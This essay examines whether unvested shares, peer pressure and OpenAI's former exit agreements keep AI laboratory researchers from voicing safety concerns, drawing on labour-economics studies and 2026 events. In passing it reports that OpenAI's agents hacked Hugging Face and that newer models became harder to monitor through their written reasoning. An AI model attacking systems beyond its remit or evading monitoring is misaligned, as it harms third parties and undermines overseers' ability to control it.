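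The question is a good one for a researcher to ask herself, but the answers are weak evidence of whether money binds employees. If Ngo asks current employees, he misses anyone who set a figure, reached it and left, and hears from those who keep raising theirs. The answers also depend on what counts as having money. If the invented researcher decided in 2024 that $10 million would be enough, she passed that figure on paper in April 2026, but at the listing seven months later she still had only $1.3 million in cash. She could honestly say that she had enough and still be afraid of losing it. An employee who always wants more may be adjusting to a rising share price, as Kahneman and Tversky would expect, in which case money does bind her.

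Asking researchers early on how much cash they would need to speak freely would be a better test. If a researcher wrote down $10 million in 2024, sold that much stock in 2027 and still kept quiet about something that worried her, she would know that money wasn't the obstacle.

Researchers can't sell their prestige before leaving, as they can their shares. A researcher who resigns gives up her place among the few people who know what the newest models can do, though she may gain standing elsewhere. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 90 million views in under a day, according to *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a Time article republished by The Bhutanese. But the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called the post "sanctimonious doomer posting", and many researchers seem to have feared that kind of reception. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI,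 a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times, in a report also run by The Irish Times, that people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they were scared of seeming alarmist or extreme.

### The case for staying

Before he resigned from Anthropic, Coxon discussed the decision with many colleagues and found that they broadly agreed about the risks. He told Booth that "this atmosphere of almost resignation" kept them in their jobs. They had accepted that the race to build more powerful AI was happening, and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. A researcher whose colleagues all share her worries and stay anyway can easily conclude that staying is reasonable.

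A fatalist expects the race to go the same way whether she stays or leaves, so she has no strong reason to do either. Coxon also described a belief that gives people a reason to stay. In his resignation thread, quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff believed they had to build the technology themselves because no one else would act responsibly. He had spent only four months at the company, according to NDTV, but a colleague who stayed gave a similar explanation. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he added that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones.

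A belief this profitable to the person who holds it deserves some suspicion. An employee who stays for the sake of the world also keeps her unvested shares, so we can't tell from her staying which reason matters more to her, and she may not know herself.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, thinks people can mislead themselves in this way even when money plays little part. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he wrote that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Bengio was mainly a university professor in those years, so unvested shares in an AI laboratory can't have been the cause. If love of the work was enough to mislead him, it could also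 mislead an Anthropic engineer, even if she were paid in cash instead of shares.

Bengio conceded that researchers have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race, since their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claims that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and that each American company must beat its rivals to it because only that company would use the technology morally. In his view, no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. He asked researchers who truly put safety first to leave, and offered LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, as an example of where they might go. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.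 Bengio was therefore also recruiting, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

The best reply to Bengio is that insiders can do things that outsiders cannot. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, had all worked on safety there. Korbak investigated why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor through the reasoning they write out before acting. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he was also the technical contact for METR, an outside group that investigated the incident. Wang coined the term "pacing", which later gave a petition its name, and Balesni discussed limits on unmonitorable models with board members and executives. They described this work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. A researcher at LawZero could not have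 done most of it. If the three had resigned a year earlier, OpenAI might have replaced them with people who cared less about safety.

That reply works better for some researchers than others. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If he had stayed, he would have helped make the models he feared more capable. To justify staying, a worried pretraining researcher has to believe that her influence over colleagues and executives outweighs what her work adds to the race. A safety researcher needs somewhat less influence to justify staying, unless Bengio is right that her work mainly helps the next model to ship.

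Insiders can also pressure management. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that staff objections work partly because companies fear that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", making it harder to hire and keep staff. An OpenAI investor similarly told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

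But this sort of pressure works only if people might leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that loyal members of an organisation are slower to leave and more likely to complain from within, and that complaints are more effective when leaving is a real option. If managers know that a researcher has $39 million at stake, they have reason to doubt that she will leave. A belief that she should stay no matter what weakens her position in the same way, even if she owns no shares.

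Hirschman's idea also suggests that loyalty does not always keep people quiet. Even after their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and they urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. Their loyalty to the mission gave them a reason to object to the management. Loyalty to a chief executive or a group of friends will often discourage people from objecting.

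### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The best-known collective protest in the industry supported a chief executive. Within days of the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Altman returned after five days, under pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025).

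Altman's dismissal put in doubt a pending sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so anyone hoping to sell had an obvious reason to want him back. But one more signature on the employees' letter hardly changed the chance of rescuing the sale, so an employee who cared only about her shares could have left the signing to others. Nearly everyone signed, which suggests that money wasn't the only motive. Employees may also have felt affection for Altman, or anger at a board that had explained very little.

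Peer pressure is just as plausible. Signing early carried a small risk, because the board might have won, but once 600 colleagues had signed, it was riskier not to. In a company of that size people would notice a missing name, and if the others went to Microsoft there would be little reason to stay. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed, although he had sat on the board and helped dismiss Altman. He said that he regretted his part in the dismissal and wanted to reunite the company. He may have meant it, but he had also just learned that almost everyone he worked with had sided against the board.

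Comparing employees who could take part in the pending sale with those who had joined too recently would only slightly help to separate these motives. Suppose half the staff were too new to sell. Even if all of the 70 or so people who didn't sign came from that half, 82% of the new employees would still have signed without any prospect of cash from the sale. That would show that most people didn't need the sale as a reason to sign. Money could still have motivated the new employees, though, because they also held shares that would have lost most of their value if the company had fallen apart.

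Loyalty, peer pressure and money each gave employees a reason to sign the letter, so the signatures don't show which motive mattered most. Signing required very little sacrifice, and nobody had to carry out the threat to leave. If Altman had stayed away and Microsoft had offered worse terms, resignations would have been much better evidence of employees' motives than the letter was.

### Speaking together in 2026

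In 2026 serving employees began to make public statements that had no obvious benefit for their shares. The largest was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,300 laboratory employees signed. It appeared on 28 July and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The list of signatories had 1,134 entries that day, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it. Simon Willison noted that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

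The letter was easy to sign because its demands were modest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised its authors for calling only for preparations and leaving out the full extent of the dangers. That let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they didn't want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day.

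The logarithmic model gives a rough estimate of how much signing in a large group reduces the expected loss from speaking out. According to Korbak and his colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed. If the company had dismissed ten of them at random, and each dismissed employee had lost everything she had at stake, each signatory would have run a risk of about 2.5%. For someone with the invented researcher's wealth after her first sale, losing everything at stake is a loss of 2.42 in the model, so a 2.5% chance of it is an expected loss of about 0.06. That is a third of what the veteran with $10 million in savings would lose by giving up $2 million. OpenAI's endorsement then removed most of that small risk.

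Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared abuse from strangers or visa problems rather than trouble at work. But if so many people would not put their names to a mild letter that their employers liked, a harsher one would surely lose many more. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, so unless it has shrunk since then, at most about a tenth of its staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. More than nine-tenths signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman, which would have rescued the share sale. Bringing back a popular boss and regulating AI are different enough causes that money needn't explain the gap, but the gap is what we would expect if wealth binds researchers to their employers.

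The reaction to Coxon's resignation on 8 September is harder to dismiss as dissent that carried little risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. Marks published his own warning. Anthropic was ten weeks from its listing, and if wealth binds researchers to their employers, employees with shares should have been at their quietest then.

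Hubinger and Marks took some risk by speaking four days before Dario Amodei published his own essay calling for slower progress, but the risk was probably modest. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best and that he thought the danger from present models was low, as the company's own risk report had said. A company spokesperson responded mildly that Anthropic had always been open about both the benefits and the unprecedented risks of AI, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. Even the 10% estimate was unremarkable, because the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a similar chance of catastrophe from loss of control over AI, as Nolan pointed out.

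Others soon followed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Other current employees spoke on camera for the website From Inside. Steele was hardly defying her superiors, since Pachocki had already written that no laboratory had made enough progress on safety to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

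Leahy called the change "a bit of a dam break". Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes how one can happen. In his model, each person joins a protest once a certain number of others have joined. If one person in a crowd of 100 will act alone, another will join one protester, a third will join two, and so on, everyone ends up protesting. Without the person who needed only one companion, the protest stops at a single protester, although the crowd's opinions have barely changed. Anthropic's employees seem to have been in a similar position. According to the Irish Times, one of them wrote in a group chat about Coxon's post that "it's what we've all been saying" and "it's just public-facing now".

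This is the best evidence for the third view. Between June and September the employees' contracts stayed much the same and the approaching listing raised the value of what they could lose, yet more of them spoke out. Money can't explain a change in that direction, but having others speak out alongside them can, and so can fear, since the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many people who had been calm.

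Two days after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, an attempt to help workers make harder demands together. It aims to help them "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin asked those who stayed in their jobs to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". A company is unlikely to endorse a campaign to make it keep a promise it wants to drop, so members would have the protection of a group but not their employer's approval.

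Opinions about extinction are also safer to share than facts about a particular model. In 2023, Altman and Amodei both signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, so an employee who repeats the warning reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. They replied that they had acted within their jobs and the rules at the time, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. A research manager at OpenAI said that the company doesn't fire people for voicing concerns and that he fully agreed with their recommendations, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Even on his account, an employee who can safely call for a slowdown in public may still be fired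 for what she tells an outside evaluator.

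## How unvested pay keeps employees in place

Around the time of Anthropic's listing, employees would have given up nearly $25 million each, on average, in unvested shares if they had left. Across the company, these unvested holdings came to about $46 billion in options, based on figures in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and about $85 billion in restricted stock units, based on figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*.

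Labour economists have studied deferred pay since the 1970s, mostly to learn why employers use it and whether it makes people stay. Whether it makes people keep quiet depends on how likely a company is to dismiss its critics.

### Pay as a bond

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler asked how a government could stop its inspectors from taking bribes when it catches few of the corrupt ones. They proposed a bond. Each new inspector would pay a deposit, receive interest on it every year as extra salary, and get it back on retirement. An inspector whom the government dismissed for misconduct would lose it. If the government catches one bribe-taker in five, a bond of more than $50,000 makes a $10,000 bribe a bad bet. More generally, if p is the chance that the government finds out and G is the size of the bribe, a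 bond B is large enough when

pB > G.

Few recruits could afford such a deposit, but an employer can get much the same effect by holding back part of their pay, for example as unvested shares. The researcher never hands over any money, but she will lose valuable shares if the company dismisses her.

Becker and Stigler designed their bond to punish corruption, but it deters any other conduct that leads to dismissal just as well. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, provided the real reason is legal. An employer may also have a financial motive to dismiss people shortly before their shares vest, because it can grant the forfeited shares to somebody else. A company that did this often would find it harder to recruit, since candidates would stop trusting its offers, but a single case that looked like an ordinary dismissal would do its reputation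 little harm.

Edward Lazear extended the idea to a whole career in *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979). Suppose a worker produces $100,000 of value every year, and her employer pays her $70,000 a year in the first half of her career and $130,000 in the second. Ignoring interest, she earns what she produces over her whole career. But halfway through, the employer still owes her for the underpaid years, so she will work hard to keep her job. This pay schedule also explains mandatory retirement. A worker who earns more than she produces has little reason to retire, so the employer sets a date.

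The pay of the invented researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024 has risen far more steeply than that. The 10,000 options that vest each month were worth about $164,000 in January 2026 and $817,000 at the listing, more than two years' base pay for a staff engineer. Unlike Lazear's worker, she didn't accept low wages at the start in exchange for higher pay later. The increase came from the share price, and neither she nor the company could have planned it.

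### Why companies pay ordinary staff in shares

A cash bonus paid after four years would also give employees a reason to stay, so it isn't obvious why companies use shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) points out that an ordinary employee's behaviour has a trivial effect on the value of a large company, so owning shares gives her little financial reason to work harder. The invented researcher's $41 million in shares was about 0.003% of Anthropic, which was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the listing price. If she gave up her weekends for a year and made the company $10 million more valuable, her shares would gain about $270.

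Paul Oyer suggested a better reason in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004), summarised in Chen's *Employee Stock Options* (2025). When an industry booms, rivals raise their offers, and a company that pays only salaries has to keep renegotiating them. Pay in shares adjusts without renegotiation, because the boom that raises rivals' offers usually raises the company's share price too. In a slump, rivals' offers and the share price both fall, and the company isn't stuck with salaries it can no longer afford.

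In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005), Oyer and Scott Schaefer then used data on middle managers' option grants to test whether grants of that size made sense as a way to motivate employees, keep them, or attract recruits who were optimistic about the company's prospects. They rejected motivation because the grants were too small to change how hard anyone worked, but found them consistent with keeping staff and attracting optimists.

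If Oyer is right, an AI researcher forfeits the most by leaving when the field is advancing fastest, because that is when investors bid up the shares. She may discover something alarming about a new model just when its abilities have doubled the value of her unvested grant. Other laboratories will be offering higher pay too, but that only helps if she wants to work for one of them.

Unvested shares also affect who takes the job. In *Self-Selection and Turnover in the Labor Market* (1976), Joanne Salop and Steven Salop considered an employer that spends money on training recruits and can't tell which of them will soon leave. Suppose it offers $350,000 a year plus $800,000 in shares that vest after four years, and a competitor offers $500,000 a year in cash. Someone who expects to stay four years would get $2.2 million from the first employer and $2 million from the competitor, so they choose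 the first. Someone who expects to leave after two years would get $700,000 from the first and $1 million from the competitor, so they choose the competitor. The first employer therefore attracts people who expect to stay, without having to ask about their plans.

Some of the loyalty at an AI company may predate the first grant of shares. A candidate who suspects she will fall out with management over safety should value unvested shares less than a candidate with no such doubts, and may never join. Optimists are more likely to accept. Chen describes an experiment by Hales and colleagues (2015) in which people chose between a fixed wage and pay of the same expected value tied to a share price. Those with a more optimistic disposition tended to choose the share-linked pay. But several Anthropic employees have said they are optimistic about the company's revenue and pessimistic about humanity's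 chances.

### Refresher grants and the cost of leaving

One refresher grant postpones the day when an employee can leave without forfeiting anything. If she gets a new one every year, that day never comes. Suppose a company gives an employee shares worth R at the start of every year, and each grant vests evenly over four years. By the fourth year she has four grants running at once. Just after the newest one arrives, she has still to earn all of it, three-quarters of the previous year's, half of the one before that and a quarter of the oldest:

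R + ¾R + ½R + ¼R = 2.5R.

Over the next twelve months a quarter of each grant vests, R in total, leaving her with 1.5R unvested on the day before the next grant. The new grant takes her back to 2.5R. However long she works there, she would lose between 1.5R and 2.5R by leaving.

If each grant vests over n years instead of four, the unvested total ranges from (n − 1)R/2 to (n + 1)R/2. The restricted stock units that Dario Amodei received in June 2025 vest in twelfths, mostly quarterly, according to Financial Express. That suggests a schedule of about three years, and yearly grants on such terms would leave between R and 2R unvested. The total would reach zero only if each grant vested within a single year, and then for just one day.

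While the share price is steady, this forfeiture matters less than it seems. Suppose R is $1 million. If the employee stays, $1 million of shares will vest in each of the next four years. A rival that offers her $4 million of its own shares, vesting over four years, will pay her the same amount. She gives up $2.5 million of unvested shares by moving but is no worse off, because those shares were payment for work that she will now do for the rival.

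This changes if the share price rises tenfold just after her latest grant and then stays flat. The company still grants her $1 million a year, but that now buys a tenth as many shares as before.

| Years since the price rise | Unvested, just after the yearly grant | Vests over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $16 million | $7.75 million |
| 2 | $9.25 million | $5.5 million |
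| 3 | $4.75 million | $3.25 million |
| 4 | $2.5 million | $1 million |

She will earn $26.5 million in shares if she stays for the next four years. The rival's standard offer still pays $4 million, so moving now costs her $22.5 million. Her incentive to stay comes almost entirely from grants that the company made at the old price, and it shrinks as they vest. If the company had kept the number of shares in each grant the same, she would have between $15 million and $25 million unvested for as long as the price held.

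For many people at Anthropic, the rise was more than tenfold. Options granted in June 2025 had an exercise price of $2.38, and the listing price seventeen months later was 35 times that. An employee who received a four-year grant that June had vested little more than a third of it when the company listed.

Uncertainty about the share price is another reason to delay leaving. Pfann's *Options to Quit* models a worker who faces a fixed cost if she leaves. She should accept another job only if it beats her present one by more than that cost plus the value of keeping her choice open. An employee with unvested shares who stays this month can still leave next month, when she will know more about the share price, but if she leaves now and the price then doubles, she usually can't get those shares back.

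### Whether people leave when their shares vest

Angela Ahrendts announced in 2013 that she would leave Burberry, the British fashion company she ran, for a job at Apple. She stayed for almost another year, until an £8 million grant of Burberry shares had vested. Studies that looked for this behaviour across many companies had often failed to find it. One difficulty is that companies may give the longest vesting periods to the people rivals most want to hire, so people with long vesting periods may leave often even if the vesting holds them back.

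Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, used an American accounting rule to get around this. FAS 123-R, which regulators adopted in December 2004, made companies record stock options as an expense, including unvested options they had already granted. Companies could avoid the charge on those older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect, and 723 did. Their chief executives' options vested 19 months early on average. A chief executive who then left could take an extra $0.8 million in options, about as much as her usual annual grant of shares and options.

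The companies that did this might have differed from others in ways that also made executives leave. But the deadline depended on when a company's financial year ended, which it had chosen long before. Companies whose year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, and those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. The two groups had similar departure rates before the rule. Departures rose at the first group, and a year later at the second.

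Where a company accelerated the vesting of one standard deviation more of its options, the estimated share of chief executives who left voluntarily each year rose from 5% to 21.2%. For a wider group of top executives, departures rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. In a 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues also checked outside directors, who hold little unvested equity, and found they were no more likely to leave. It is hard to think of anything except the vesting that would have affected executives but not directors and reached one group of companies a year before the other.

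Ordinary employees respond too, though by less. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied American companies that gave options to large parts of their workforce. In the three years after a big grant, the number of people leaving each year fell by about 2% of the workforce. If a company gives options to half its staff and normally loses 20% of all staff each year, that means the departure rate among recipients falls from 20% to 16%. The effect appeared only when the stock market had done well since the grant, as we would expect if people were staying for the value of their options.

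In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, departures rose enough to reverse 87% of the earlier fall. The grant mostly delayed departures and hardly changed their total over the four years. Some of these companies made a second large grant, which would have kept a few people longer and made the reversal look smaller. At a company that makes a new grant every year, employees still have unvested pay when an earlier grant vests, so their wait can last much longer.

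*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that options delayed departures by three to five months on average. The study used records of individual employees, which Chen describes as coming from Chinese firms listed in the United States. It compared how many option owners quit in each period with an estimate of how many would have quit if no vesting date had been near. Shortly after a vesting date, the quitting rate was 88% to 239% higher than estimated, so a rate of 2% would have become roughly 4% to 7%. Dismissals showed no such pattern.

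A wait of three to five months is short in most careers, but it can delay a warning too long. If a researcher wants to resign over a model that her company plans to release in the spring but waits until her next shares vest in the summer, the public won't hear from her until after the release.

### From executives to researchers

The biggest effects were found among executives, who differ from AI researchers. A chief executive can often retire, and there are few jobs like hers. But Jochem and colleagues found that departures also rose among executives who were young or new to the job, so their result doesn't depend on people near retirement. They warned that their estimate strictly applies only to companies that brought vesting forward because of the deadline, and might not hold for those that would never have done so.

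Surveys and experiments that Chen reviews found that ordinary employees tend to value their options above what a standard pricing formula gives, while chief executives usually value theirs below it. If researchers also overvalue their options, a dollar of unvested options should do more to keep a researcher than an executive. Many researchers know enough mathematics to derive the formula, but they may still be too optimistic about the share price.

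Boudreau and colleagues studied top American executives between 1996 and 2006 and found that they left more often when the share price had fallen below the exercise price of their options, even after allowing for the options' remaining value. The pattern differed considerably between chief executives and other executives. Anthropic's share price is unlikely to fall that far, since it would have to drop by more than 96% from the listing price to reach the average exercise price of $2.91.

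*Broad-Based Equity Compensation, Employee Turnover, And Unit Performance*, a dissertation on the shops of a large retail firm, however, found that vesting rules were associated with lower turnover only among staff who were not managers. If executives also respond strongly to vesting, then responsiveness does not simply rise or fall with seniority.

The closest comparison to AI is probably the semiconductor industry, where companies also compete for scarce technical staff. *The effects of firm specific incentives (stock options) on mobility* (Chila and Devarakonda, 2024) found that employees with options were less likely to move to another firm, and argued that options make people more likely to start their own companies. If that holds for AI, unvested shares may do more to keep a researcher from joining a competitor than from founding one.

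These studies make it very likely that unvested shares delay AI researchers' departures, but they don't show by how much. The executives responded to a change of $0.8 million, while the invented researcher had $16.8 million unvested at the listing, and none of the studies covers ordinary employees with close to that much.

### Rivals that replace forfeited shares

A competitor can remove the cost of leaving by replacing the pay an employee would forfeit. When Marissa Mayer left Google to run Yahoo in 2012, Yahoo gave her $14 million of restricted stock units to partly replace what she forfeited. Recruiters call this a make-whole grant, and it is common for executives.

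In AI, the largest offers can be worth many times the unvested shares an employee would lose by leaving, so those shares are a small obstacle for the people who get such offers. Meta offered some senior researchers and executives hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases as much as $1 billion, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in August 2025 with one-off retention bonuses, some worth millions.

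Technology companies have also tried to avoid competing for staff by agreeing not to hire each other's employees. Aldatmaz and colleagues note that Google, Apple and other Silicon Valley firms did this illegally, and that a class action over it ended in a $415 million settlement in 2015. Vesting is a legal way to get some of the same effect.

Make-whole grants, which replace the shares a recruit loses by leaving her old employer, do little for dissenters. Companies offer them because they want the recruit's work, so they are available to a researcher who moves to another laboratory to do similar work. If she resigns to join a university or a small non-profit, or to spend a year warning the public, probably no one will replace $16.8 million. A competitor may also hesitate to hire someone who has just criticised her last employer in public, because she could criticise it too.

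A researcher who moves to another laboratory can criticise her old employer without worrying about losing unvested shares. But the replacement shares from her new employer normally vest over several years too, so she has the same worry about criticising that company. Readers may also discount what an employee of one laboratory writes about another.

### The end of the cliff at OpenAI

Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped its vesting cliff, and both Fortune and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relied on the Journal's report. The Journal also reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, explained the change to staff, and that Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change that summer.

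A new employee at OpenAI might receive $6 million of shares that vest monthly over four years, which matches the company's average of $1.5 million a year. If her grant had a twelve-month cliff and OpenAI dismissed her at the end of her eleventh month, she would lose all $6 million, including about $1.4 million for work she had already done. Without a cliff, she would keep the $1.4 million and lose $4.6 million. Removing the cliff protects pay for past work, but more than three-quarters of the grant is still at risk.

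The cliff also gave a new employee who had become worried about the company a strong reason to stay quiet until it ended. In her eleventh month, staying quiet for one more month would have earned her $1.5 million, because twelve months of shares vested at once. Now each month earns her $125,000.

In Salop and Salop's terms, a cliff puts off people who aren't sure they will stay. Removing it makes OpenAI more attractive to a researcher who has doubts about the company and wants to see it from the inside before deciding. Anthropic also seems to have shortened its cliff since 2024. When Jacob Coxon left after four months there, he was two months from receiving his first shares.

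### Staying and keeping quiet

The vesting studies described here all measured how many employees left. They did not track critical memos, awkward questions at staff meetings or calls to journalists, so they don't show whether pay that keeps employees at a company also keeps them quiet.

An employee who speaks up risks the same unvested shares as one who resigns, but is much less likely to lose them. If the invented researcher resigned at the listing, she would lose $16.8 million of unvested shares. If she objected to a decision and stayed, she would lose them only if the company dismissed her. Assuming a 5% chance of dismissal, her expected loss would be $840,000, one-twentieth of the cost of resigning. A grant that makes resignation this expensive gives an unhappy researcher a reason to complain instead, and it keeps her at the company, where she can see unreleased models and talk to the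 people who build them.

That argument works only while the chance of dismissal is low. An employee who sends a worried memo to her manager probably runs very little risk. If she gives test results to an outside group without permission, she might put the chance of dismissal at one in two, which makes her expected loss $8.4 million. So unvested pay should do little to discourage mild internal criticism, but much more to discourage the disclosures a company most wants to prevent.

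Delayed departures may add to the number of critics inside a company. If options keep people for several months after they would otherwise have left, some of them will be unhappy with the management, and they will have less reason than their colleagues to care about promotion. But they still have to avoid dismissal until their shares vest, so the easiest course is to do their work and say little.

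A critic who keeps her job may still miss out on refresher grants. In the example with yearly grants of R, each missed grant costs her R but also reduces what she would forfeit by leaving. Without new grants, her unvested shares fall from 2.5R to 1.5R after one year, 0.75R after two, 0.25R after three and zero after four.

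## Whether a company can take back vested shares or buy silence

At the listing, resigning would have cost the hypothetical Anthropic researcher $16.8 million in unvested shares but left her with $24.6 million in vested ones. If her employer could take the vested shares too, she would have much more reason to keep quiet, even years after resigning. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that it could take their vested shares.

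### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's employees held their profit participation units through a holding company called Aestas. Under its agreement, Aestas, LLC (2023), the company would cancel all of a departing employee's units, including the vested ones, unless she signed a general release of claims within 60 days. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, and many employers ask for one, so the condition may have looked harmless to a new recruit. But the release had to be acceptable to the company in "form and substance", which let OpenAI choose the wording when the employee was already leaving.

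The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing employees required each of them to promise not to sue, and not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. The non-disparagement promise had no end date, and it listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so even a true criticism could break it. The employee also had to keep the release secret forever from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser and immediate family, and she was liable if one of them talked. All she received in return was the right to keep units that had already vested.

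If she broke these terms, OpenAI could recover the units and its legal fees. The release made no exception for units she had already sold, so even cash from a tender offer may not have been fully secure.

She had seven days to sign the release before it became void. According to Vox, one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. Another was told that not signing "could impact your equity". California law gives a departing employee at least five working days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement, and seven days usually include five. Under the Aestas agreement, she still had more than seven weeks after that deadline to sign a release, but only if OpenAI offered her another one.

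Most people signed. One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The Aestas agreement let the company's manager decide who could sell, so he could have kept units worth millions of dollars on paper and never been able to sell them.

OpenAI could also remove a holder and cancel her vested units, either for "cause" or because it decided in good faith that her continued membership would be materially adverse to the company. The wording was narrower than Vox's description of a power over any employee OpenAI dismissed, but OpenAI could plausibly have applied it to a public critic. It could also backdate the cancellation to the day of the offence, and the holder would then have to repay any profits the holding company had distributed to her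 since that day.

Another clause let OpenAI buy a former employee's units at any time for their fair market value. The company was worth about $80 billion in May 2024 and $852 billion in March 2026, so a critic bought out at a fair price in 2024 would have missed a large gain, even allowing for the new shares OpenAI issued in between.

### The reports of May 2024

Piper (2024) revealed the terms on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned the same week. Outsiders had wondered why so few former employees would explain their departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left without signing, said he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to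 the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy.

Altman apologised the next day, saying he hadn't known what was happening and should have. He invited worried former employees to contact him (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

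On 22 May Vox published documents that cast doubt on these explanations. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in April 2023, and Kwon had signed an exit letter that stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. His signature is weaker evidence than Gizmodo suggested, since chief executives sign long agreements they haven't read closely, and he may have meant that he didn't know how his staff were using the clause. Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because the letter was short. Some people at OpenAI certainly knew, since its representatives were emailing departing employees that spring to warn them about their equity.

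On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the employee had signed an exit agreement. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* reported that the company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and said it would drop them from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. The standard release bound only the employee, so the exception probably applies to people who negotiated their own terms, who are likely to be senior.

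Outsiders couldn't easily check who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the weeks after the memo, said that the agreements had silenced hundreds of former employees and that few had publicly confirmed their release. Its title refers to a practice of some internet companies, which publish a statement that they have never received a secret court order for customers' data and delete it if one arrives. Similarly, a former employee who has signed a secret agreement can't admit it, but she can decline to say that she is free to speak.

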